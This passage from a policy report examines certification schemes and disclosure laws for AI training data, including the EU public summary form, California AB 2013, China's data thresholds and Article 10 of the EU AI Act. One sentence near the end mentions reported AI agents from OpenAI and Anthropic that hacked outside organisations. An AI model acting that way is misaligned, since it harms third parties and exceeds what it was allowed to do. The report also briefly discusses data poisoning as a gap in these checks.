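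The fees also limit how much checking is possible. At $150 an hour, even the top first-year fee of $6,500 would pay for about 43 hours of a specialist's time, which is enough to read contracts and ask difficult questions but not to trace the ownership of millions of documents. The certificate is best understood as a specialist's check on the developer's own account of its data. That is more than most developers offer, and a developer that lied to get certified would be embarrassed if a lawsuit later revealed the truth.

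The certificate covers only consent, so a model could qualify even if its training data was full of errors or poisoned. A developer that trains on books without consent won't qualify, even if a court rules that the training was lawful.

### South Korea's error rates

South Korea has gone furthest towards certifying data as a product. A data industry law that took effect in 2022 lets the Ministry of Science and ICT designate certifiers. Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Launches Full-Scale Data Quality Certification System* reports that the ministry planned to choose certifiers by reviewing documents, inspecting their premises and having them present to an advisory group. The designation is therefore a form of accreditation, which many private seals lack.

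The certifiers began with structured data, meaning data in tables, in November 2023. In 2024 the ministry extended the scheme to unstructured data, such as text and images, and to companies' data management systems, according to GCA's *Expanding data quality certification to include unstructured data* (2024). The ministry and the Korea Data Agency, a state body, then published guidelines for applicants, according to MLex's *South Korea publishes guidelines on data-quality certification processes* (2025).

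The certifier scores a dataset on indicators that include completeness, validity, consistency, accuracy, accessibility and uniqueness. It then grades the dataset by its conformity rate, the proportion of the data that meets the criteria: A for 99%, B for 97% and C for 95%. WISESTONE, one of the designated certifiers, states that it evaluates the content of the data as well as its management. Unlike the other schemes, this one requires someone to examine the data itself.

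Much of the data that gets a grade was never meant for training AI models. Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Capital Obtains 'A Grade' in Data Quality Certification* reports that the car-finance company earned an A for 177.4 billion records in its system for loans, customer consultations and accounts. SeeLab's business is closer to AI training. Its software generates synthetic images under different weather, lighting and camera angles, and WISESTONE gave one of its synthetic datasets an A, according to VentureSquare's *SeeLab Acquires Data Quality Certification 'Class A'*. The software can produce more than 100 items a minute, or 144,000 a day, so most of the data SeeLab sells could soon be data that WISESTONE never examined.

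A published threshold is more useful than an assurance that a process exists, but a single percentage can hide serious problems. The medicines dataset, in which 99.2% of the sampled answers were correct, would earn an A on accuracy alone. An A allows up to 2,000 faulty entries in a dataset of that size, eight times the 250 that someone had altered to promote a painkiller. None of the six indicators covers permission to use the data, so the 30,000 stolen entries wouldn't necessarily affect the grade.

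An average can also hide faults in particular languages, as Kreutzer and colleagues found. OSCAR, one of the collections they examined, would deserve an A on its average across all sentences, even though most lines were wrong in some languages. A certifier could fix this by reporting a rate for each language, if it could find readers for each one.

### Marketplaces, accountants and other checkers

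Sites that sell or share datasets also do some vetting. A commercial marketplace typically requires sellers to identify themselves and to warrant in a contract that they have the right to sell, and it may review a listing before publishing it. This gives the buyer someone to sue, which can be more useful than a certification seal. But the marketplace usually earns money when a sale goes through, so it is not a disinterested third party, and it seldom has the means to investigate where a seller's text came from. Sites that let people post datasets for free have even less reason to check. The licence labels that Mahari and colleagues checked on Hugging Face show the risk of relying on a listing.

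Korean policy treats certification as a remedy for this. When the ministry launched the scheme, it said it expected certificates to stimulate the trade in data, presumably because a buyer who can see a grade needs to know less about the seller. With a grade, the buyer would need to ask less about errors in the data but would still have to ask about rights.

Accounting firms sell assurance, which usually results in a report instead of a certificate. PwC's British firm launched a service called Assurance for AI in 2025, and its large rivals have developed similar ones. The accountant usually follows an international standard called ISAE 3000. The client makes a specific claim, for example that it excluded every site on a given list from its corpus. The accountant tests the claim and gives an opinion with either "reasonable" assurance or "limited" assurance, which involves less testing. This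 format could suit training data well, since it can deal with one narrow claim at a time and the report describes what the accountant did. But the accountant may restrict the report to the client and a few named readers, in which case the public learns nothing from it.

Some certifiers examine the working conditions of the people who produce the data. Fairwork, a research project based at the University of Oxford, assesses conditions along a company's supply chain, including those of data labelers. Fairwork's *Certification FAQs* gives a typical timeline of six to 12 months, with follow-up audits 12 to 24 months later. A client can stop after an audit and an action plan, or continue to full certification and a badge. The badge does not certify that the labels are correct, though underpaid, rushed annotators seem likely to make more mistakes.

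The applicant normally pays the certifier in all of these schemes, and the later discussion of mandates covers how this affects the certifier's incentives. Certifiers may also sell advice. SGS offers training and a "gap assessment" before the audit. *KFIA to Boost Trust in Fintech Technologies and Services* (Lee, 2026) reports that WISESTONE signed an agreement with South Korea's fintech association in August 2026 that covers both certification and consulting for the association's members.

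| Scheme | Object certified | Main evidence | Does the checker inspect the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly Trained | A company, organisation or product, for consent to use its training data | Written submission | Not as a rule |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A management system for AI | Policies, interviews, sampled records | Only incidentally |
| ISO/IEC 5259-3 | A process for managing data quality | Procedures, metrics, records of datasets | Only to test the process |
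| Korean data quality certification | A dataset or a data management system | Conformity rate on set indicators | Yes, for a dataset |
| Fairwork | Working conditions in the supply chain | Risk assessment and follow-up audits | No |

Fairly Trained is unusual in publishing its prices. Firms that certify management systems generally quote each client a price based on its number of staff and the complexity of its work.

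### Which frontier developers hold a certificate?

Anthropic announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft have announced certificates for some of their AI services. These certificates show that an auditor examined how the companies manage AI, but they do not certify the documents used to train Claude or Gemini.

Fairly Trained's certificate would cover the data's origin, and its price is trivial for a frontier developer. But it requires consent, and most of the web text in a frontier developer's corpus belongs to people who never agreed to its use. Even Ai2, which has been open about Olmo 3, would fail for this reason. A developer that uses only openly licensed text, as the makers of Manacá-1B did, might qualify, but it would have far less to train on.

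This does not show that frontier developers have something unusual to hide, because no existing scheme suits them. The one scheme with a clear rule on the data's origin excludes the way they build their models, the management standards don't cover what is in the corpus, and there is no public record of the Korean scheme grading a corpus anywhere near ten trillion tokens. A certifier that wanted their business would first have to write a standard for a corpus that is mostly unlicensed and far too big to read. Under such a standard, it might certify that the developer had honoured robots.txt, for example, or had scanned every image against a particular list of hashes.

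### Who is buying, and how large is the market?

Copyright is the clearest reason to buy a certificate. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books, and a company that builds a product on someone else's model may worry about being sued too. Music companies were prominent among Fairly Trained's first clients, probably because they sell to film-makers, advertisers and record labels, who are used to clearing rights and can't use a song that might infringe copyright.

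Corporate purchasing is another source of demand. *Leading corporations proposed data provenance standards aims to enhance quality*, from the IAPP, the privacy profession's main association, describes a "trust deficit" among companies that deploy systems without clear information about where the systems' data came from. A certificate gives a purchasing department documentation to keep on file, and it can serve that purpose without being very informative. This may explain why companies that already hold several ISO certificates find it natural to add another. AI Clearing had four before it applied for ISO/IEC 5259-3 certification.

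Insurers could increase demand for certification, but there is little sign of it yet. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A business that loses cover because of these exclusions has more reason to ask its suppliers for evidence about their data. But no insurer is known to offer lower premiums to developers whose training data is certified.

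In South Korea, some of the demand comes from the state. The head of the Korea Data Agency told parliament in October 2026 that the agency helps companies get their data certified and improve its quality (방 2026, *양재수 데이터산업진흥원장 "고품질 데이터 발굴 및 확산 매진"*, in Korean). The agency's voucher programme, which supplies businesses with training data and related services, had more than 18 applicants for every place this year. Korean companies evidently want data, at least when the government helps to pay for it, but it is harder to say how many would pay the full price of a certificate.

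No credible estimate exists for the market for certifying training data alone. Forecasts for "AI governance" include software, consulting and compliance work of every kind, so any share assigned to training data certification would be a guess. The available figures suggest a very small market outside South Korea. Fairly Trained would earn $600,000 a year in certification fees if it had 100 clients, all in its top price band. SGS issued its first ISO/IEC 5259-3 certificate only in late 2025. ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are more common, but they mostly cover something other than training data.

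## What must developers disclose about their training data?

Two laws now require frontier developers to describe their training data. The EU's AI Act requires a public summary of the training content of every general-purpose AI model on the European market. California's AB 2013 requires similar documentation for generative AI. Neither law requires an audit, and nobody requires frontier developers to have their training data certified.

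### The EU's public summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires developers to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training data on an official form. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form and guidance on completing it. The duty covers open-source models as well as commercial ones, and data from every stage of training. It doesn't cover documents that a finished model retrieves to answer a question, unless the model is also trained on them.

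In the first part of the form, on general information, the developer identifies itself and the model, gives the date of its newest data, describes the languages in the corpus and picks a size range for each kind of data. For text, the choices are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The boundaries are 1 million and 1 billion for images, and 10,000 and 1 million hours for audio and video.

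These ranges reveal little. Manacá-1B, trained on about 20 billion tokens, and Olmo 3, trained on about 300 times as many, would fall in the same range. Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* likewise found that the ranges often group very different models together, while the questions about sources do distinguish developers.

Those questions make up the second part. The Commission wanted to protect trade secrets, so the detail required depends on how the developer got the data.

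| Source | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | A name and link for each large one, and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rightsholders or their representatives | Yes or no, and the kind of data (text, images and so on) |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are already publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Pages the developer crawled | The crawlers' names, purposes and behaviour, the dates, the kinds of site, and a list of the top domains |
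| User data | Whether it came from AI chats or other products, and which products |
| Synthetic data | The models that generated it |
| Anything else | A description |

A public dataset counts as large if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of its kind that the developer used. Wikipedia and Wikibooks make up 0.04% of the Olmo 3 mix, so a developer with a similar mix would not have to name them.

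Developers must disclose even less about private data on the form. Suppose a developer quietly bought the medicines dataset. If the purchase counted as a licence from rightsholders' representatives, the developer would tick "yes" and "text". If not, it would write a general description. Either way, the online pharmacy could not learn from the summary that its customer records were in the model's training data.

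The list of domains may be the most informative item on the form. A developer must list the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken from each. Small and medium-sized companies must list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A national newspaper would probably appear on the list, but a novelist's small website might not. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped an unlisted domain.

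The rule is also badly drafted. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025) explains that the think tank had proposed separate lists for text, images and video, but the official wording seems to allow a single combined list. The law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* points out that it is also unclear whether developers should measure content by file size, tokens or something else. An hour of video can take up as much disk space as a thousand novels, so a combined list ranked by file size could consist almost entirely of video sites.

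A bigger gap is that the rule covers only pages collected by the developer or someone working for it. A developer that gets the same pages from Common Crawl has to name Common Crawl but not the sites in it.

In the third part of the form, which covers processing, the developer describes how it respected website owners' opt-outs from text and data mining, which EU copyright law lets them make, and how it removed illegal content such as child sexual abuse material. It does not have to explain how it selected data to make the model more capable. For example, Ai2 would not have to disclose its decision to repeat its highest-scoring web pages up to seven times.

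The form therefore covers lawful origin and harmful content, out of the five things people mean by "good data", and partly addresses breadth of coverage through the question about languages. It has no questions about whether the data is accurate or whether anyone has tampered with it.

### Deadlines and fines

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The AI Office, the Commission body responsible for these rules, gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before the duty began have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and may omit information if they explain why they can't provide it. Open Future worries that developers will present new models as updates of old ones to get the later deadline.

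A new model's summary is due by the day the model goes on the market. If the developer trains the model further, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data changes the summary significantly.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The AI Office may check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly and demand corrections, so it could act against a developer that left the domain list blank. But the European Commission states that it will supervise the duty without a "work-by-work assessment" or checking whether a developer used specific content. Without such checks, the office is also unlikely to detect a false summary that is complete and plausible. A novelist who suspects that a particular book is in the corpus has to try mediation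 or go to court.

### California's twelve topics

AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who makes or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use in California, whether free or paid, if the system or the modification came out in 2022 or later. According to Perkins Coie's *AB 2013*, the bill's main sponsor, Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, wanted to help consumers judge whether to trust a system. The text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) defines training to include testing and validation, so developers must also describe the data they use for those.

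California's *Civil Code section 3111* (Public.Law) requires a "high-level summary" of training data that covers twelve topics. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* addresses them for all of the company's systems together in fewer than 300 words.

| Topic | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners | Public data, data from partners, and data from users, trainers and researchers |
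| How the data serves the system's purpose | It helps the systems understand language and the world |
| Number of data points | Trillions of tokens |
| Types of data points | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content |
| Copyright, trademark or patent protection | Some data may be under copyright, and some is in the public domain |
| Whether purchased or licensed | Some data comes through partnerships with third parties |
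| Personal information | Some data may include it |
| Aggregate consumer information | Some data may include it |
| Cleaning and processing | Various techniques to improve performance and accuracy, and steps to reduce personal information |
| Period of collection | Since about 2018, and continuing |
| Date of first use | 2021 |
| Synthetic data | Yes |

Readers learn almost nothing from this disclosure that was not already obvious. The law requires developers to say whether the datasets include personal information, and "may include" does not answer that. The date of first use is also odd, since OpenAI had already released GPT-3 in 2020. Perhaps the company meant only the systems that the law covers.

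The law exempts systems whose only purpose is security and integrity, systems whose only purpose is flying aircraft in the national airspace, and defence or national security systems available only to a federal body.

AB 2013 has no penalty of its own. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* adds that the law doesn't define "high-level" or contain any mechanism for compliance. Enforcement would probably come through California's Unfair Competition Law, under which the Attorney General and local prosecutors can sue businesses that break other laws. Penalties are up to $2,500 per violation, but it is unclear whether a missing document would count as one violation or one per user. According to Simpson (2026), xAI sued the Attorney General in *xAI v. Bonta* to prevent him from enforcing AB 2013.

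### What Anthropic and xAI posted

According to *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, Anthropic's California document is more structured than OpenAI's but not much more revealing. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes both companies' filings as broad and well short of detailing particular datasets. Goodwin expects other developers to copy these filings, since many had been waiting to see what the leading companies would do.

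In *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, the blogger modelrepublic reports that an AI-text detector classed Anthropic's document as entirely machine-written. The detector could be wrong, and a machine-written document can be accurate. However, the file's title still contained the word "DRAFT", so the document may not have been prepared with much care.

xAI's answers on the EU form show how a developer can fill in a box without supplying what it asks for. In xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), the company responds to the request for domain names with kinds of site, such as academic repositories and patent databases. Under crawler behaviour, where the form suggests mentioning paywalls and robots.txt, xAI writes only that its crawler scans public pages and rescans them for updates. Its later summary is more informative about the company's own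 data. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5 Update for Grok 4.6* (2026) includes posts from X, the social network xAI owns, among the sources.

### Grading the summaries

For the first few months, the leading developers published no summaries. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reproduces everything the documentation for GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 said about training data, one to three sentences for each model. All three developers had signed a code of practice that committed them to the duty. Open Future suspected that each was waiting for another to go first, since nobody could fine them until August 2026.

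In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) set out to grade the summaries but had found only five by January 2026. These came from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash, the image-generation company Bria AI and Microsoft. Microsoft's, for its Phi-4 model, was a "data summary" that followed the form's structure but did not claim to be the official document.

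The researchers divided the form into 242 small checks called metrics. For instance, the box for the developer's name and contact details became two metrics. An evaluator scored each metric 1, 0.5 or 0 and weighted the score by importance, and a second evaluator verified the results. Each metric belongs to one of six dimensions. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up the transparency grade, while accessibility and comprehension make up the usefulness grade.

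The Swiss summary, for the Apertus family of models, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's scored 33% and 25%. Microsoft answered a question about its data sources by writing that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

Two of the researchers work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which has continued the count. The lab published *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) in the week that enforcement began. By early December, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency*, the lab had found 80 summaries and graded 64 of them. It could find no summary for another 46 models that it thought needed one, including 14 from Google, six from Anthropic and four from OpenAI.

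The number of summaries doubled in four months, but so did the number of models without one. The lab found summaries for 66% of the models on its two lists in August and 63% in December. Both percentages are rough. One summary can cover several models if the answers are identical, so some of the 46 models without a summary may not need their own, and the lab may have overlooked summaries for others.

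| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Luciole Base | OpenLLM France | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | Nvidia | B | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
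| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

No summary from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI has received more than a C+ for transparency or a C for usefulness. The best grades went to small developers that build their models openly, some of them with public funding. Cost can't explain the difference, because frontier developers have more money to spend on completing the form than small research teams do.

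The comparison is somewhat unfair, though. Bria AI scored 100% for transparency in all five sections on data sources, but it trained only on licensed data, and the form has very few questions about that. A developer with one simple source will find it easier to get an A than one that combines crawled pages, user chats, purchased datasets and the output of other models. The researchers also scored optional boxes as if they were mandatory, to reward extra detail, so a low grade doesn't prove that a summary breaks the law.

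A high grade means that the developer filled in the form well, but it does not prove that the summary is true. Although "correctness" is one of the six dimensions, the evaluators had only documents to work from.

Some omissions are hard to excuse under any scoring system. Developers that crawl the web must list the domains, yet the AI Accountability Lab reported in August that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Most developers that used Common Crawl didn't identify which snapshots they used, although Ai2 accounted for all 104 of its own. Mistral didn't name its crawler, so website owners couldn't tell which one to block. xAI's section on illegal content contained no measures against child sexual abuse material.

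The lab also had trouble finding the summaries. OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation. Blankvoort and colleagues recommend that the AI Office host every summary on one central website, which would be cheap and would remove most of the uncertainty about which ones are missing.

### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office used its new powers within weeks. It made its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, found the request document more complicated than its title, "Simple request for information", implied.

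Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (in French) reports that the office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the office had contacted developers that hadn't published the training-data form or hadn't answered informal questions about copyright. The office also asked some developers of the most advanced models about security. Virkkunen did not name the companies.

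Companies are legally obliged to answer the Commission's requests. If one doesn't, the Commission can send a second request, after which it can fine the company for failing to respond. It can also evaluate models itself, order specific changes and, as a last resort, fine a company for breaking the rules.

No fine or order over a training-data summary has become public since then. The best-known follow-up, covered in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), concerned AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that hacked outside organisations, not training-data summaries. When Virkkunen described the requests at a summit in Dublin, she gave security, external evaluation and monitoring as examples, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). In early December the AI Accountability Lab still described the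 inquiry into summaries as under way. The requests may have prompted some of the summaries that appeared after August, but developers also released many new models in those months.

Mätzler reports that the AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The whistleblower channel may be the Office's best way to learn that a summary is false, since an employee who worked on the data would know.

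### Are the summaries worth having?

Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that these laws focus on the wrong information. People can know what is in a dataset without knowing why the developer put it there, and those reasons determine whose data gets in and whose interests suffer. For example, outsiders don't know how the leading developers' crawlers decide which pages to collect. Orr cites research suggesting that such decisions can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites run by institutions. Orr thinks more detail wouldn't solve this, because documentation written afterwards makes improvised decisions look orderly. Orr calls the current disclosures "transparency theater", a phrase borrowed from the legal scholar Evelyn Douek.

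This criticism is partly right, since the EU form leaves out how developers select data for capability. But the argument fits researchers' needs better than copyright holders'. A novelist cares more about whether a developer copied a book than why, and a longer list of domains would help show whether it did.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) accept in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that the form has serious shortcomings, but call it the best chance, for now, to glimpse what goes into the leading models. Open Future thinks the summaries could be useful even if they never help an individual. If they show that every developer trains on nearly the same public web, lawmakers might focus less on policing how companies acquire data and more on sharing the proceeds with the people who produce it.

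Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* compares the training data summaries required by AB 2013 with nutrition labels, which food manufacturers resisted for decades. Nutrition labels are easier to verify, because they give measured quantities that an inspector can check by buying the product and testing it. Nobody can check "trillions of tokens" that way. A summary is most useful when it commits the developer to something definite. If a company ticks "no" to training on users' chats, a former employee can contradict it and a customer can hold the company to its word.

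Developers give two main reasons for keeping their disclosures brief, the first of which is trade secrecy. In its California lawsuit, xAI called its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The Institute for Law & AI replies that a company with a clever new filtering method could disclose that it filters its data without revealing how. That argument seems right for the summaries that the two laws require. The exact mix of sources is probably a valuable secret, given the trouble Ai2 took to find a good mix, but developers don't have to disclose it on the EU form.

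The other reason given against disclosure is that developers already work with copyright holders. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (2025) reports that Mark Gray, OpenAI's copyright policy counsel, told California lawmakers not to make developers tell copyright holders whether their works are in the training data. Gray pointed to the company's contracts with news organisations such as the Associated Press. Those contracts don't help a writer who has no deal and can't find out whether there is anything to negotiate over.

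Orr suspects that developers also disclose little because they fear lawsuits, as do Blankvoort and colleagues. The owner of any source a developer names could sue, and Anthropic's settlement with authors shows how expensive such claims can be. This gives developers a good commercial reason to write as little as possible, but it doesn't justify the AI Office accepting vague answers, because the AI Act's stated purpose in requiring summaries is to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights.

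## Which rules set standards that the data itself must meet?

Disclosure laws such as Article 53(1)(d) and AB 2013 regulate only how developers describe their data. A developer could therefore fill in the EU form truthfully and in full for a corpus full of errors and still comply. A smaller group of rules sets standards for the data itself.

China limits how much illegal or harmful content companies may leave in the training data of public chatbots and image generators. The EU AI Act will require the data behind high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to suit the system's purpose. The EU's health data law will require a quality label on publicly funded health datasets. Only the Chinese rules set pass marks or apply directly to the kind of general-purpose model that frontier developers build.

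### China's pass marks

Article 7 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires companies to use data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and have a legal basis for using personal information. Companies must also take effective measures to improve the data's "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity". The *Interim Measures* cover services for the public in mainland China, so a model that a laboratory keeps for its own research is exempt.

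The numerical thresholds come from technical standards. They appeared in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from China's national committee on cybersecurity standards (TC260). Two national standards from China's market regulator (SAMR) and standards agency (SAC) took effect on 1 November 2025 with the same thresholds. Their *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) covers the whole service, and their *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025) covers only the data.

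A company that follows these standards works through its data in five steps:

1. Before collecting from a source, it checks a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", it must not collect from that source.
2. After collecting, it checks a sample again. If the content is over the same 5% limit, it must not train on that source.
3. It filters all the remaining data with keywords, classifiers, human readers or other methods.
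4. People read at least 4,000 items chosen at random, and at least 96% must be free of the listed risks.
5. Software scans a random sample of at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that must be free of them.

A source can be a web domain, a data supplier or an open dataset. Under TC260 and the data standard, the 4,000 items come from the whole corpus, while the service standard requires 4,000 for each type of data, such as text or images.

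A company can pass the manual test with at most 160 faulty items in 4,000. For a corpus the size of the Olmo 3 mix, which has 3.87 billion documents, the software would have to scan 387 million documents and could flag up to 7.7 million without the corpus failing. Without the filtering step, a corpus built entirely from sources that only just met the 5% limit would fail both tests.

The data standard also requires each source to supply at least 1% of the data of its type. Taken literally, this would limit a company to 100 sources of Chinese text, which would be unworkable if every website counted as a source, so companies presumably count a whole crawl as one. Another rule requires anyone who trains on foreign data to combine it with a "reasonable" proportion of domestic data, but neither standard defines "reasonable".

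The numbers have less legal force than their precision suggests, because both national standards are recommendations (indicated by the T in their "GB/T" reference numbers). The service standard puts the 4,000-item and 10% tests in an appendix "for reference", although the data standard has them in its main text. Companies still have a strong reason to follow them, because they need to file with the government before launching a public service.

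### What the Chinese standards count as a fault

The service standard lists 31 risks in five groups, as TC260's document did.

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false and harmful information |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age, occupation or health |
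| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, using someone's likeness without permission |
| Failing the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or unhelpful content in medical or financial information |

The 5% limit applies to the 29 risks in the first four groups. TC260's pass rates count all 31.

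Many governments would want some of this material kept out of a chatbot's training data, but the first group also covers political speech. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, translated an early draft of the data standard, SAMR and SAC's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024). CSET notes that the draft's idea of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. *China is worried AI threatens party rule* (Woo, 2025) describes the Chinese government as worried that AI could threaten the party's rule and destabilise society.

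The requirements for keyword lists suggest that the government cares most about the "core values" risks. A list should have at least 10,000 keywords, with at least 200 for each of these risks and 100 for each kind of discrimination. The requirements set no minimum for copyright or privacy, which keywords can't detect well anyway. TC260 also barred companies from training on information that China blocks online, but the 2025 service standard does not repeat this clause.

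Suppose a Chinese chatbot company buys the medicines dataset from the earlier example. The seller's contractor copied 15% of the dataset from an online pharmacy, so an assessor who knew this could reject the whole source for violating the pharmacy's rights, but the assessor would not learn it by reading the answers. The service standard requires a company that buys data to get and review commitments and supporting documents about the data's source, quality and safety. This might expose the contractor if the company asks for more than a signed promise.

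The 250 answers that someone altered to promote a painkiller would almost certainly remain in the dataset. They make up 0.125% of it, and the data standard only recommends checking for poisoned data, so a company can skip that check and still conform.

### From self-assessment to filing

The company may assess its own data or hire someone else to do it. Under TC260's rules, an in-house report must be signed by the company's legal representative, the manager responsible for the assessment and the person responsible for its legal part. The report marks each requirement as "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable", with evidence. A company that misses a requirement must explain why. If it took some measures but they fell short, it must also describe how it plans to comply, and its overall result is "partially met". Missing a threshold therefore does not automatically keep a service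 off the market.

The company submits its report to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, as part of the filing process. Filing is compulsory for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes nearly every public chatbot. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, describes the process as it stood in 2024, based on official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers. The company also submits its annotation rules, blocked keywords and test questions, and gives provincial officials accounts that they, or possibly contractors, use to test the model. The company may have to retrain the model several times before the CAC is satisfied.

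Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to registration or licensing. In Bit Wise's account, officials can keep a model offline until they like its answers, which supports calling it licensing. By 28 February 2026, 796 services had completed the process, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* (2026). The legal guide Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) warns that the CAC may take down public services that haven't filed, especially those with many users.

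Article 19 of the Interim Measures lets inspectors demand an explanation of where training data came from, along with "technical, data, and other supports". But in an ordinary filing, officials test the model themselves and seem to accept the company's own figures for the data. Bit Wise's account does not mention officials opening the corpus. In its note on the service standard, CSET doubts how far China can enforce the stricter requirements while its AI companies are competing so fiercely.

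### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the AI Act requires the data that developers use to train, validate and test a high-risk system to be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and without errors, judged against the system's intended purpose. It sets no percentages for these criteria. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal would have required data to be "free of errors and complete" without qualification, a standard that no large dataset meets.

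High-risk systems include those for certain sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and those built into products that already need third-party safety checks. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025) explains that developers of these systems must document their design choices, where the data came from, how they cleaned and labelled it, and what they assumed it measures. They must also look for biases and gaps in the data and address them.

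A company might train software on 60,000 past applications for nursing jobs at Lisbon hospitals and plan to sell it to hospitals across Portugal. The data is clearly relevant, but it may not be representative. Nurses in the Azores may have different work histories, and if only 900 of the applicants were over 55, the software might rank older nurses badly. The company could fix this by adding another dataset, since Article 10 lets several datasets meet the standard together. But the article doesn't determine whether 900 older applicants are enough.

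For most high-risk uses, including recruitment, the company assesses its own compliance. Products that already need a third-party check generally need one for their AI too. National authorities can then demand full access to the datasets, whereas the AI Office does not need to open the data to check a public summary. The maximum fine for breaking the rules is the same as for a missing public summary.

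### The missing European standard

A European standard is supposed to spell out what Article 10's adjectives mean in practice. Once the Commission has formally recognised such a standard, authorities will presume that a company following it complies with the parts of the law it covers. Work on the draft data standard, prEN 18284, began in September 2024. According to *Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, the draft defines metrics for qualities such as representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. The page doesn't mention pass marks, and without them the nursing company would still have to decide how many older applicants it needs.

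Davenport, who leads the working group on the standard, outlined the draft as it stood in June 2025. It treats raw data and annotations separately, and includes checks for poisoning and bias in both. It also covers how organisations release, maintain and retire datasets. The part on using datasets stresses the "semantic independence" of test data, which presumably means that a company can't test a system on reworded versions of its training examples.

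A companion draft, prEN 18283, deals with bias. Davenport asked for outside help with its measures of bias, and for more input on how organisations should manage datasets. The group had also decided not to standardise Article 10(5), which allowed developers to use sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, when "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. This was partly because nobody knew how to turn phrases like "strictly necessary" into a technical standard.

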